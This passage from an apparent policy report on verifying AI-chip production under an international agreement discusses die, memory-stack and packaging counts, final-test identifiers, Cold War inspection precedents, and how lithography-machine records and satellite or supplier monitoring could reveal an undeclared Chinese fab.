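Harack and colleagues doubt that states would accept mutual verification of advanced chip production, and they expect "intense pushback" unless someone finds a method that protects trade secrets. Companies such as TSMC and Nvidia owe part of their lead to those secrets, and their governments would treat a leak as an economic and perhaps a military threat.

This argument mostly concerns a more intrusive task than counting dies. Harack and colleagues want to know whether a finished chip contains a hidden circuit that would defeat verification. Finding out requires detailed knowledge of the design and the manufacturing process. To count dies, a verifier needs the codes on wafers and masks, the size of the dies and the number that pass, but not furnace temperatures or etching recipes.

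Some of the remaining information is sensitive. The yield is a trade secret, because a competitor who knows it can work out what each chip costs to make. Inspectors who listed SMIC's machines would also learn which foreign tools it has and perhaps how it got them, and the United States could use that list to tighten its export controls. China would probably insist that nobody use inspection data for that purpose, but American officials would still know what the inspections had revealed.

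*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving ways of sharing data. It also focuses on the integrity of chips rather than their number, but the approach suits counting well. A neutral body could hold the wafer records and tell the other side only how many good dies the fab made and whether the scrap was all accounted for. Without the number of wafers, the other side could not calculate the yield.

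The host would also need to know that an instrument on a lithography machine was not a spying device. The two sides could build the instruments in pairs and let the host pick one of each pair to take apart. This seems workable, because the instrument only has to read codes and count. The host has a strong secrecy argument against giving a rival's engineers free access to its fab, but that argument is weaker against a narrow set of counters run by a neutral body.

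### The missile factories at Votkinsk and Magna

No state seems to have let foreign inspectors count the output of an advanced chip fab. The closest Cold War precedent is the monitoring of missile plants under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 people at the other's plant.

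Votkinsk was difficult to monitor because it was still making the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans had to confirm that each missile leaving the plant was a permitted type. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle big enough to hold a relevant missile, and in some cases x-ray it. The arrangement lasted thirteen years. Inspectors did not enter the factories, so the hosts could keep their work inside confidential.

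The INF Treaty shows that rivals will accept permanent inspectors at the gates of very sensitive factories, but gate inspections alone would not be enough at a fab. An SS-25 missile weighed about 45 tonnes, while the 200,000 hidden dies in the yield example would weigh about 240 kilograms. Spread over a year, that is less than 700 grams a day, which one employee could carry out in a lunch box. A single SS-20 at the Votkinsk missile plant would also have proved a violation, but an undeclared AI die looks exactly like a declared one, so inspectors at the gate would learn little without a running count from inside the fab.

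Iran accepted monitoring closer to what a fab would need. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA was to monitor the places where Iran made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Like AI chips, centrifuges are manufactured goods that a state could hide and use later. Baker lists item counting, item numbering and daily inspections among the methods the deal provided for at various facilities. The monitoring ended when the deal later collapsed, and monitoring of fabs could end the same way.

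A treaty right to inspect is not enough either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but none has ever done so. Continuous monitoring avoids this problem because nobody has to make an accusation to start it. The same paper cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. These inspectors work for the US government, so they are a precedent for the daily routine of monitoring but not for admitting a rival state's inspectors.

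Equipment for counting a fab's output would also take time to develop. According to Harack and colleagues, work on the INF Treaty's methods for checking missiles began years before the two sides signed it. A wafer counter would be simpler than a missile scanner in some ways, but it would have to work in a clean room without slowing production, and both sides would have to trust it.

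## Counting at memory and packaging plants

A logic die can't run an AI model until another plant joins it to memory. Accelerators may be easier to count at the packaging and memory steps than at the fab, because they make up more of the work there. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the accelerators of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity, but about 87% of its capacity for CoWoS, its main advanced packaging process, and about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value. Apple alone probably used more of TSMC's newest wafers than all four companies' accelerators did.

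The contrast should weaken, since Epoch AI expects in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* that AI will take a growing share of advanced logic. It is also weaker inside a Chinese memory plant. Epoch AI estimates that HBM accounts for about 9% of CXMT's wafer capacity in 2026, and the rest goes to memory for phones, computers and servers. Inspectors there would do better to count finished HBM stacks than wafers.

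The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would extend monitoring to HBM production, testing, packaging and assembly. A draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would start with much the same list. Both drafts leave the counting methods open.

### From memory stack to server

HBM begins as dies of DRAM, the memory that computers use while they are running. The memory maker cuts vertical channels through the silicon, fills them with copper and grinds the wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre. It then stacks the dies on a base die, which connects them to the processor. The Samsung stacks that Chinese firms stockpiled mostly had eight layers of memory and held 16 gigabytes each. Every stack has exactly one base die, so counting the base dies used provides a check on the number of stacks.

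The logic dies and memory stacks usually sit on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense wiring. Two dies of 665 mm² and eight stacks of 11 by 11 mm would cover about 2,300 mm², so a wafer has room for roughly 20 interposers of that size. A million accelerators would take about 50,000 wafers. But many older fabs can make interposers, so a state could easily get extra ones from a plant that inspectors don't visit.

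The packaging plant bonds the logic dies and memory stacks to the interposer, then mounts the interposer on a substrate, which is a small circuit board. An X-ray of the package shows large logic dies next to stacks of memory, a combination few other products have. If the bonding fails, the plant usually loses the dies and memory too. At final test, a machine clamps each package into a socket, switches it on and checks that it works. A server maker then mounts the accelerators on boards.

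| Step | What inspectors would record | Needed for one two-die, eight-stack accelerator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stacking | Base dies used, good stacks and scrap | 8 stacks | The memory maker runs the tests |
| Interposer | Interposers received, used and scrapped | Usually 1 | Many older fabs can make more |
| Bonding | The dies and stacks that go into each package | 2 dies and 8 stacks | The state may have another bonding line |
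| Final test | Passes, failures and a new identifier | 1 test record | The plant can record good units as failures |
| Server assembly | Which accelerators are on which board, and where the server goes | 1 place on a board | Accelerators can sit in storage first |

A state could stockpile finished accelerators before installing them in servers, and inspectors who counted only servers would miss them. Nvidia, for example, had about 700,000 finished H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI.

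### Identifiers at final test

Under Baker's plan, states would have to give every cutting-edge AI chip a unique identifier and report its identifier, location and specifications to an international organisation. The plan doesn't specify when the chip gets its identifier. Final test seems the best time, because every accelerator has to go through it individually and is switched on for it anyway.

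The test machine could write a permanent number into the logic die by burning tiny fuses, and the chip could generate its own cryptographic key pair. Inspectors would register the number and the public key. If the plant later gave the same number to a second chip, that chip would fail the check because its key would not match the registered one.

The register would be much more useful if it also listed each accelerator's parts. A fab can record on each die its wafer and its position on that wafer, and standard HBM stacks have serial numbers that a tester can read. The entry for one accelerator would then list two dies and eight stacks, and no die or stack could appear in two entries.

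A parts list also solves a timing problem. Epoch AI assumes that a typical logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. A state selling a million accelerators a year would therefore have about 150,000 between the start of packaging and sale. If inspectors compared one month's dies with the same month's accelerators, they would find gaps even if no chips were hidden. With a parts list, they can compare each accelerator with its own dies.

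The register covers only accelerators that go through declared test machines. Inspectors could fit those machines with counters so the plant couldn't test a chip on them without registering it. They would still need to look for undeclared test equipment elsewhere.

American export rules already require a simple memory balance for some individual shipments. Under an exception created in December 2024, a seller can export some HBM without a licence if it goes straight to the packaging site. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, the site has to confirm in writing that it packaged the chips and sent them to the named designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security can ask for that record, bars sales to distributors under the exception, and requires exporters to report certain discrepancies.

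The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, as issued in January 2025, also gives packaging firms a role by letting approved ones vouch that a chip has too few transistors to count as a restricted AI chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives the limit as 30 billion transistors, rising in later years only for chips without HBM. Both rules show that governments can require packaging plants to report, but the rules produce few records about China. The HBM exception doesn't cover packaging at Chinese facilities that make advanced chips.

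### Three counts that should agree

For an accelerator with two logic dies and eight memory stacks, let *G* be the number of good dies that packaging plants use, *M* the number of stacks, *F* the number of finished accelerators and *X* the number of failed packages. Then

*G*/2 = *M*/8 = *F* + *X*

Inspectors get *G* from the fab's output and *M* from the memory maker's, after subtracting whatever is still in storage. *F* and *X* come from the packaging plant.

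Suppose a state uses 2 million dies and 8 million stacks to assemble a million accelerators, of which 900,000 work and 100,000 fail. It wants to hide 100,000 of the working ones. The table shows how many assembled accelerators each count would imply.

| What the state falsifies | From dies | From memory | From packaging | What inspectors find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Agreement |
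| Packaging | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 200,000 dies and 800,000 stacks are missing |
| Packaging and dies | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 800,000 stacks are missing |
| Packaging and memory | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 200,000 dies are missing |
| All three | 900,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 | Agreement |
| Only the number of failures | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Agreement |

If the state understates only the packaging count, both of the other counts reveal it. In the third case, the state adds a second lie to the false yield from the previous section. The fab records 200,000 good dies as rejects, and the packaging plant leaves 100,000 accelerators off its books. Only the memory count reveals this, and the two false counts agree with each other, so inspectors can't settle a disagreement by trusting the majority.

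To make all three counts agree, the state has to falsify them in the right proportion, with four missing stacks for every missing die. This would involve a lot of people if the fab, the memory maker and the packaging firm were independent companies, but they may not be. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Huawei controlled firms making both advanced logic and memory, and that its network aimed to cover packaging too. If one company controls all three sets of records, comparing them is not much better than checking one. Inspectors would therefore need a physical check at each plant, such as control of the scrap, which would expose a false yield at the fab.

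In the last case, the state declares 800,000 working accelerators and 200,000 failures when the true numbers are 900,000 and 100,000. The three counts can't reveal this, because a failed package uses as many parts as a working one. Inspectors would have to count the failures and test a sample, as with the fab's rejects. Half of the declared failures would work, so testing five at random would give a 97% chance of finding a working one.

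The comparison also cannot detect parts that were never counted. If a state took logic dies from a secret die bank, added smuggled HBM and packaged them on an undeclared line, the declared plants' figures would still agree.

Small counting errors could also hide some accelerators. If inspectors know the numbers of dies and stacks to within 1% each, and the errors are independent, the difference between the two counts is uncertain by about 1.4%, or 14,000 accelerators in a million.

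### A memory balance for Huawei

Epoch AI has published a rough memory balance for Huawei, which shows how the method works with poor data. Epoch starts with the 13 million memory stacks that Chinese firms stockpiled before the American controls and assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It then subtracts the stacks used to make about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. At a packaging yield of 80%, those chips took 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million could make another 280,000 910Cs in 2026 at the same yield.

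Epoch AI had to assume the packaging yield, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Packaging yield | Stacks used | Stacks left | 910Cs they could still make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.1 million | 2.3 million | 215,000 |
| 80% | 7.6 million | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| 90% | 6.8 million | 3.6 million | 410,000 |

Industry sources told CSIS that the yield for the 910C is about 75%. TSMC's older CoWoS process yields 95% to 99%. A verifier inside the plant could count the failures instead of choosing between these figures.

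The opening figure of 13 million stacks is easier to confirm. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, so inspectors could check most of the figure against one South Korean company's sales records. No foreign company has similar records for memory made in China. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimated that Chinese firms would produce about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 accelerators. Those two numbers agree only if "dies" means stacks, since 7 million stacks at a 70% yield, with eight per accelerator, would be enough for about 610,000 accelerators. Patel and colleagues had forecast only 2 million stacks from CXMT.

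Even the lower forecast may be too high. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites Korean reporting that CXMT's HBM3, the generation after HBM2E, was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production in 2026.

### Designs that change the count

The fixed ratio of two dies to eight stacks applies to the Ascend 910C. Huawei is already replacing that chip with newer designs that make some of the counts less useful.

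The Ascend 950PR, half of Huawei's expected output in 2026, seems to use memory similar to that in phones. Huawei calls it in-house HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*, so inspectors could not tell the type of memory from its name on a declaration. If Epoch AI is right about the memory, identifying AI chips by their HBM would miss 750,000 accelerators, or about 43% of Huawei's computing capacity for the year. Inspectors could still count the memory modules in each 950PR, but they couldn't check the total against the memory maker's output, because CXMT makes the same kind of memory in large volumes for other uses.

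The line between ordinary memory and HBM may also become less clear. LaPedus's *AMD, Qualcomm Debut New Packaging Technologies* describes a Qualcomm design that stacks phone-type memory dies inside the same package as the AI chip. An agreement would do better to define an accelerator by its computing performance and memory bandwidth than by the name of its memory.

**In-house memory.** Huawei is due to present a new HBM design at an engineering conference on 16 February 2027. According to *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026), the design bonds five layers as whole wafers, includes the memory controller, and has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the HBM4 standard. It is unclear whether any Ascend chip will use it.

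Bonding whole wafers would change how inspectors count. A maker that bonds whole wafers can't discard bad dies before stacking, as it could if it stacked dies individually. If 95% of the dies in each layer worked and the failures were independent, only 77% of five-layer stacks would have no bad die. But each set of bonded wafers has a fixed number of die positions, so inspectors would know how many stacks, good and bad, it should produce.

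Huawei's own memory might also lack a standard serial number, and the number of stacks per accelerator could change with each model. Inspectors would have to X-ray a sample of every model to confirm the stack count. They should count stacks rather than gigabytes. Huawei lists the 950DT with either 96 or 144 gigabytes, so the same total in gigabytes could supply different numbers of accelerators.

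**Packaging at many firms.** There seems to be no public breakdown of how much Ascend work each of China's packaging companies does. More plants require more inspectors and create more shipments to match. Ownership records may not show which plants operate together. Patel and colleagues described two SMIC fabs that exchanged wafers on an overhead track although American rules treated them as separate. A similar link between packaging plants would let parts bypass the gates, so inspectors should treat connected buildings as one plant, whatever their legal names.

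A Huawei patent suggests replacing the full interposer with small bridges between the dies, according to TrendForce. Inspectors would then have no large interposers to count, though they could still count the dies and finished packages. The 950PR's memory may not need wiring as dense as HBM's, in which case a plant with less advanced equipment might be able to attach it.

Huawei has also begun stacking logic dies on top of each other in a phone processor, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip that uses it in 2030, and an accelerator might then need four logic dies instead of two. The phone chips would complicate inspections sooner, because Huawei ships tens of millions of phones and their dies would go through the kind of bonding line used mostly for AI chips elsewhere. Inspectors could then no longer tell which products were accelerators by looking at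 what went through the line.

| Change | Adopted in China by late 2026? | Effect on counting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory | Apparently, in the Ascend 950PR | The HBM count misses about half of Huawei's accelerators |
| In-house memory | Yes, but Huawei has not named the maker; the five-layer design is unconfirmed in any product | Inspectors need the plant and ratio for each type |
| Packaging at many firms | Several firms have capacity; their shares of Ascend work are not public | More plants and transfers to monitor |
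| Bridges instead of an interposer | Known only from a patent | Interposers stop being a useful count |
| Stacked logic dies | In a phone processor, with Ascend planned for 2030 | Phones share the line, and later the die ratio changes |

### Packaging or memory as the control point

The argument for counting at memory plants is that memory is hard to make. To hide 100,000 accelerators with eight memory stacks each, a state would need 800,000 stacks, and making them requires a memory fab as well as a stacking line. Packaging those accelerators over a year would mean finishing fewer than 300 a day, which a much smaller plant could do. Export controls also cover few of the bonding machines, so a state could equip a second packaging line without leaving many licence records, although the foreign sellers would know what they had delivered.

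HBM also has few Chinese makers so far. CXMT and XMC are the main ones, and TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) adds JHICC, which was working on an older generation using mature processes. In January, CXMT's and JHICC's HBM was still in early verification.

Memory still seems the weaker control point for China now. Counting at memory plants misses the 950PR, and Huawei has not named the maker of the HBM it ships, as Downing notes. Smuggled HBM stacks would also be missing from Chinese memory plants' records.

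Every accelerator has to pass through packaging and final test, whether its dies came from SMIC or an old stockpile of TSMC dies, and whether its memory is Korean, Chinese or smuggled. A count there would include chips assembled from old stock, which a count at the fab would miss. **Packaging, and final test in particular, is therefore the better place to count Chinese accelerators today**, with memory as the main check. The most serious weakness of this count is that it would miss chips from any packaging plant that isn't on the list.

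This ranking could change if Huawei follows its roadmap. Epoch AI finds no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that the company intends to keep using ordinary memory, so the HBM count should cover more of its output from 2027. But HBM should also become less scarce. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could have ten times as much wafer capacity for HBM in 2030 as at the end of 2026, and expects other Chinese firms to make meaningful amounts by then. With that much memory in the country, 800,000 missing stacks would be a small discrepancy. Counting HBM is probably most useful from 2027 to about 2028, when most new accelerators should need it and few plants can make it.

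Counting at final test should remain useful for longer, because Huawei can change the memory, the interposer and the number of dies but still has to test each accelerator. The harder problem is keeping the list of plants complete as more of them learn to do the work. Ansari warns that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls practical is getting shorter. In China, inspectors would have the best chance of finding every line if they registered the bonding and test machines before the industry expanded further.

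## Looking for a fab that has not been declared

All the counts described so far take place at plants inspectors know about. A state could avoid them all by making dies in an undeclared fab and packaging them in an undeclared plant.

Baker suggests that states could look for an undeclared fab by using satellites and other intelligence tools to watch for construction, and that the verifier could monitor suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of chipmaking machines or materials. Scher and Thiergart write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules with a whistleblower programme may be enough to detect one. Neither work estimates how small a useful secret fab could be, which largely determines how hard it would be to find.

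### The size of a secret fab

Suppose a state wants to add 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents a year by copying Huawei's Ascend 950. Each Ascend 950 counts as half an H100, so the state needs 200,000 working accelerators. If a quarter of the packages fail and each wafer gives 50 good dies, as in earlier examples, the fab has to finish about 10,700 wafers a year, or 29 a day. That is 1.5% of the capacity that Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC has at 7 nm and below.

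Chinese fabs print their advanced chips with immersion lithography machines, which shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through water to focus it more finely. These machines can make chips down to 7 nm by printing a layer in several passes, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. Under the ideal conditions assumed earlier, one machine can handle 50,000 wafers a year, so the secret fab would need only one, even if the machine ran at less than a quarter of that rate.

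The fab's electricity use might not attract attention either. If each wafer takes about 1,500 kWh, a plausible figure for a 7 nm-class process, the average load is about 2 MW. Air filters and pumps that run constantly would add to this, but the total could still be below the 10 MW or so at which searchers can reliably find data centres. The accelerators made in a single year would take about 100 MW to run.

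But even a small fab is hard to build. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, so a fab with a tiny output needs nearly as many kinds of machine as a large one. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* also lists know-how that engineers gain only through years of experience. A new fab would probably have a poor yield at first, and its engineers couldn't openly ask suppliers for help.

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that a covert fab cannot make frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex to hide, and that this will probably remain true for some years. They expect covert fabs to become feasible as the compute needed to break an agreement falls. Even then, they argue, a fab would be easier to detect than a data centre large enough to break the agreement, so hidden data centres limit verification more than hidden fabs do.

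Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a minimum size for a fab. Their argument relies partly on the small number of suppliers, including ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. That is a good reason to think nobody could secretly make chips like Nvidia's newest, but a weaker reason to think nobody could secretly make Ascend chips, which Chinese fabs produce without EUV.

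Ranking hidden chip stocks as a greater concern than a secret fab still seems right for the first years of an agreement. A state could hide accelerators it already had, while a secret fab would cost billions of dollars and might produce nothing useful for years. The fab would become a greater concern later because it could keep adding chips to a hidden stock that would otherwise not grow.

No quantitative model of covert chip production seems to have been published. The closest is the AI Futures Project's model of a Chinese effort to divert existing chips, starting a year before an agreement. According to a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, the model's 80% confidence interval was that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence, if the United States carried out its side competently. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents,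 which implies a worldwide stock of more than 100 million, at least five times the total at the end of 2025.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary of the scenario that this model supports, describes control over new chips as easy. Only a few factories can make AI chips, and both governments would send auditors to them. The summary does not cover the possibility of a factory that the auditors don't know about.

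### What a fab has to buy abroad

A verifier can look for a secret fab through its purchases. Most of the market shares below come from two Tom's Hardware articles from the summer of 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* and *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

| What the fab needs | Main suppliers | Records abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography machines | ASML, with about 98.7% of the market, and Nikon | Good |
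| Machines that coat and develop wafers | Tokyo Electron, with 89% in 2022 | Good |
| Lasers for DUV lithography | Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent, with over 80% | Good |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating | Mainly four Japanese firms; Chinese firms have under 1% of the immersion type | Good |
| Etching and deposition machines | Foreign firms, but Chinese ones now have over 40% of sales to Chinese fabs | Partial |
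| Measuring machines | Foreign firms, with Chinese ones at 25% | Partial |
| Ultrapure water, common gases and electricity | Local companies | Almost none |
| Engineers and technicians | Mostly local | Few |

Photoresist could help detect a fab that is already running. It usually expires within about a year, so a state can't stockpile a decade's supply. But the secret fab in the example would need only about 1.5% as much as SMIC's advanced lines could use. A declared fab could order that much extra and pass it on, probably without the supplier noticing.

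Satellites might see the treatment plants and storage tanks that supply a fab with water and gas. But factories that make displays, solar cells or older chips have similar equipment, and China has a great many of them. A satellite image could give inspectors a reason to visit a building but would rarely be enough to identify it as an advanced fab.

Staff at a secret fab might reveal it, but a recent case suggests that this can take a while. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* quotes the opening of a December 2025 Reuters report on a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers had completed the machine early that year, and it filled nearly an entire factory floor. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the wider programme. China kept the project out of the news for months after the prototype was finished,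 although foreign intelligence agencies may have known about it. A secret fab would have to avoid leaks for much longer to be worth building.

### Counting lithography machines

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips. Immersion lithography machines are the best ones to start with, because each costs tens of millions of euros, has a serial number and takes specialists weeks to install. The verifier could keep a balance for them:

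missing machines = foreign deliveries + domestic production − exports − certified scrap − machines found at declared sites

The count of foreign deliveries has to include second-hand machines. Inspectors should also watch machines being scrapped, since Baker warns that a state could divert machines from the site that is supposed to destroy them.

The balance has to be almost perfect, because one missing machine running at the ideal rate could print enough dies for about 470,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than 40% of China's estimated output in 2026. A real secret fab would make far fewer, because it would also need memory, packaging and all the other machines. Still, a 1% error in a count of 200 machines is two machines, one more than the fab in this example needs.

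Public figures are much less accurate than that. In November 2023, ASML's head in China told TMTPost (2023) that almost 1,400 of the company's machines were installed in the country. This seems to include measuring equipment and older lithography machines that can't make advanced chips. Another figure from that time, 600 DUV machines to be installed in China by 2025, came from a mistranslation. ASML's target was a worldwide capacity of 600 a year, according to a correction in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023).

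The best public figure is probably the AI Futures Project's estimate that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. "DUV" also covers older "dry" machines, which don't use water, but the estimate seems more likely to count only immersion machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that ASML sold China more than half of its immersion machines in 2024 and more than half of its dry machines in both 2023 and 2024. ASML usually sells about 130 immersion machines a year, so China must have bought at least 65 in 2024 alone. Adding all the dry machines would probably bring the four-year total well above 180.

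The count of 180 leaves out machines that arrived before 2021 or after 2024, and China still accounted for a third of ASML's sales in 2025. Nobody seems to have published how many of China's immersion machines have a known location.

China also has many more of these machines than its AI chips require. Under ideal conditions, about fifteen could handle all of SMIC's advanced wafers in 2026. In practice it would take more, but most of China's immersion machines are probably making memory and older logic chips. A state could move two or three of them to a secret fab without reducing its declared production of accelerators.

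### Sales and service records

ASML and the other toolmakers could supply a much better count. The five largest have 80% to 85% of the market, and all five cooperated when the House Select Committee on the CCP asked for their sales records. They sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. The committee analysed these sales by customer, but a verifier would need a list of individual machines and the buildings they went to.

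The committee also recommended that toolmakers sell only to the final user, notify the US government of exports and use location-tracking technology. It wanted to keep machines away from restricted Chinese companies, but the resulting records would also give a verifier much of the information it needs.

Service records can show where a lithography machine is now, not just where it was first delivered. An engineer usually has to visit a machine to repair it, and can see whether it is in use. Service and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2026, so the company should have extensive service records. Orders for parts that wear out, such as laser components, could also show roughly how much a machine has been used.

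These records are becoming less complete. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* relays a *Financial Times* report that Chinese fabs are upgrading their ASML machines through reverse engineering and grey-market parts. Fabs have also hired third-party engineers to prepare for a ban on servicing. A hidden machine could be maintained the same way, and ASML would have no record of the work.

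The United States may make undeclared fabs harder to find. The Dutch government still allows ASML to service machines in China, according to Bits&Chips' *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*. The MATCH Act, which was awaiting a vote in the US House of Representatives in the summer of 2026, would ban selling or servicing immersion machines there. The ban might reduce China's chip production, but it would also give fabs more reason to use unrecorded parts and engineers, and a future verifier would start with an outdated list of where the machines are.

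### Known fabs with a false purpose

Chinese companies have already found ways around a simpler kind of tool check. Many American export controls depend on who is buying a machine and what they say they will make with it, so a company that can't buy a machine may be able to get one through a neighbour.

The two SMIC fabs with the overhead track, which Patel and colleagues call a wafer bridge, are the clearest example. One makes advanced logic and is on an American blacklist, while the other can import equipment because it officially makes only older chips. In practice the two could work as a single fab, and Patel and colleagues clearly think they do, though they give no direct evidence of which wafers cross the bridge.

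Companies linked to Huawei have also had sites near advanced chipmakers. Pengjin, which was not blacklisted when Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, a blacklisted maker of advanced logic. Pensun, another unlisted company, had a fab next to SMIC. According to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, industry sources told CSIS that Pensun and another company, SiEn, had promised American suppliers that they would use the suppliers' equipment only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. The equipment seems to have helped SMIC make 7 nm chips instead.

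It can be hard even to tell which fabs the same company controls. Tsai and Li of the trade publication DIGITIMES relay South Korean reports that Huawei directly or indirectly controls seven chip companies with 11 fabs. Including research centres, the total could be 20 sites. Patel and colleagues write that a company can have machines delivered to a warehouse and later install them in any fab. They conclude that export controls should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable.

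Labels for manufacturing processes are also unreliable. The memory maker CXMT fell under American controls in 2022, then escaped them when a new rule changed how its chips were measured. Patel and colleagues write that CXMT had also renamed its process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm without changing the process itself. An agreement that covered only fabs labelled "7 nm" would encourage the same kind of renaming.

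Outsiders could see all of these fabs in satellite photographs and knew that they made chips, but didn't know who controlled them or what all the machines were for. Inspectors could find out by going inside. An agreement could require a state to declare every fab that has an immersion machine, whatever the fab is said to make. It could also treat neighbouring fabs as one site, even if nothing connects them. Inspectors would then check the machines' serial numbers and examine wafer samples, as they would at any other declared fab.

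These cases therefore don't contradict Koopmanschap and Barten, who were writing about covert fabs. They are also poor evidence that no covert fab exists, because a well-hidden one would not appear on any list of examples. But they suggest that Chinese companies can move a machine away from the buyer named in the sales record, which a state would have to do to equip a secret fab.

Research by outsiders is also getting harder. According to American Affairs, China has put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entities List for reporting that TSMC had made Huawei's dies through a third party.

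### Immersion machines made in China

Domestic production is the only addition to the machine balance that foreign suppliers can't confirm. It used to be close to zero. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners* lists only ASML and Nikon as makers of immersion machines suitable for mass production. But in July 2026, news reports said China had begun making its own in small numbers.

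Reuters named the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, citing a single anonymous source. Tom's Hardware reports that the company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first machines are for testing at the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production.

It is reasonable to be sceptical of such reports. China's 2015 industrial plan called for domestic immersion machines by 2025, but the country missed that target. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that rumours of Chinese advances have circulated for years and that China's 7 nm chips relied on stockpiled ASML machines. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE announced a 28 nm-capable machine in 2023 but never deployed it.

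The AI Futures Project used ASML's history to forecast when China's domestic machines will be in large-scale commercial use. One method starts with the 30 years between the first DUV research machine in 1988 and commercial 7 nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. The other method matches China's current prototype, which SMIC began testing in 2025, with similar ASML machines from 2007. ASML needed eight more years to build a machine capable of 7 nm, and commercial production began three years after that, which gives 2033 to 2036 for China.

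| Method | Immersion machines for 7 nm | EUV machines for 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the industries | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Comparing the machines | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast, and the AI Futures Project treats these dates as a starting point. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked for ASML, has hired former ASML engineers and can use AI in its research. It could also be slower because its suppliers of optics and other parts have less experience than ASML's suppliers had. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030.

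A verifier would have to worry before any of these dates, because a secret fab doesn't have to make a profit and could use machines that a commercial chipmaker might reject. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour. A Chinese machine a sixth as fast, running 8,000 hours a year, could still print 40 layers on 11,000 wafers, which is enough for the fab in the example. It would probably break down more often and align the layers less accurately, so the state might need several.

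### The EUV prototype

EUV light has a much shorter wavelength than DUV light, so an EUV machine can often print in one pass what an immersion DUV machine prints in several. Since China can't import EUV machines, it has to develop its own.

By the summer of 2026, the Shenzhen prototype could produce EUV light but had not printed anything on a wafer. China wants it to produce chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic. The team used parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries, according to the AI Futures Project. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart to copy them.

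Brightness is a major obstacle because a weak light source slows printing. In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex displayed a source that it said had 90% domestic content. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the source was still three to five years from mass production. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts for ASML's production machines. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, judges that China is still far behind.

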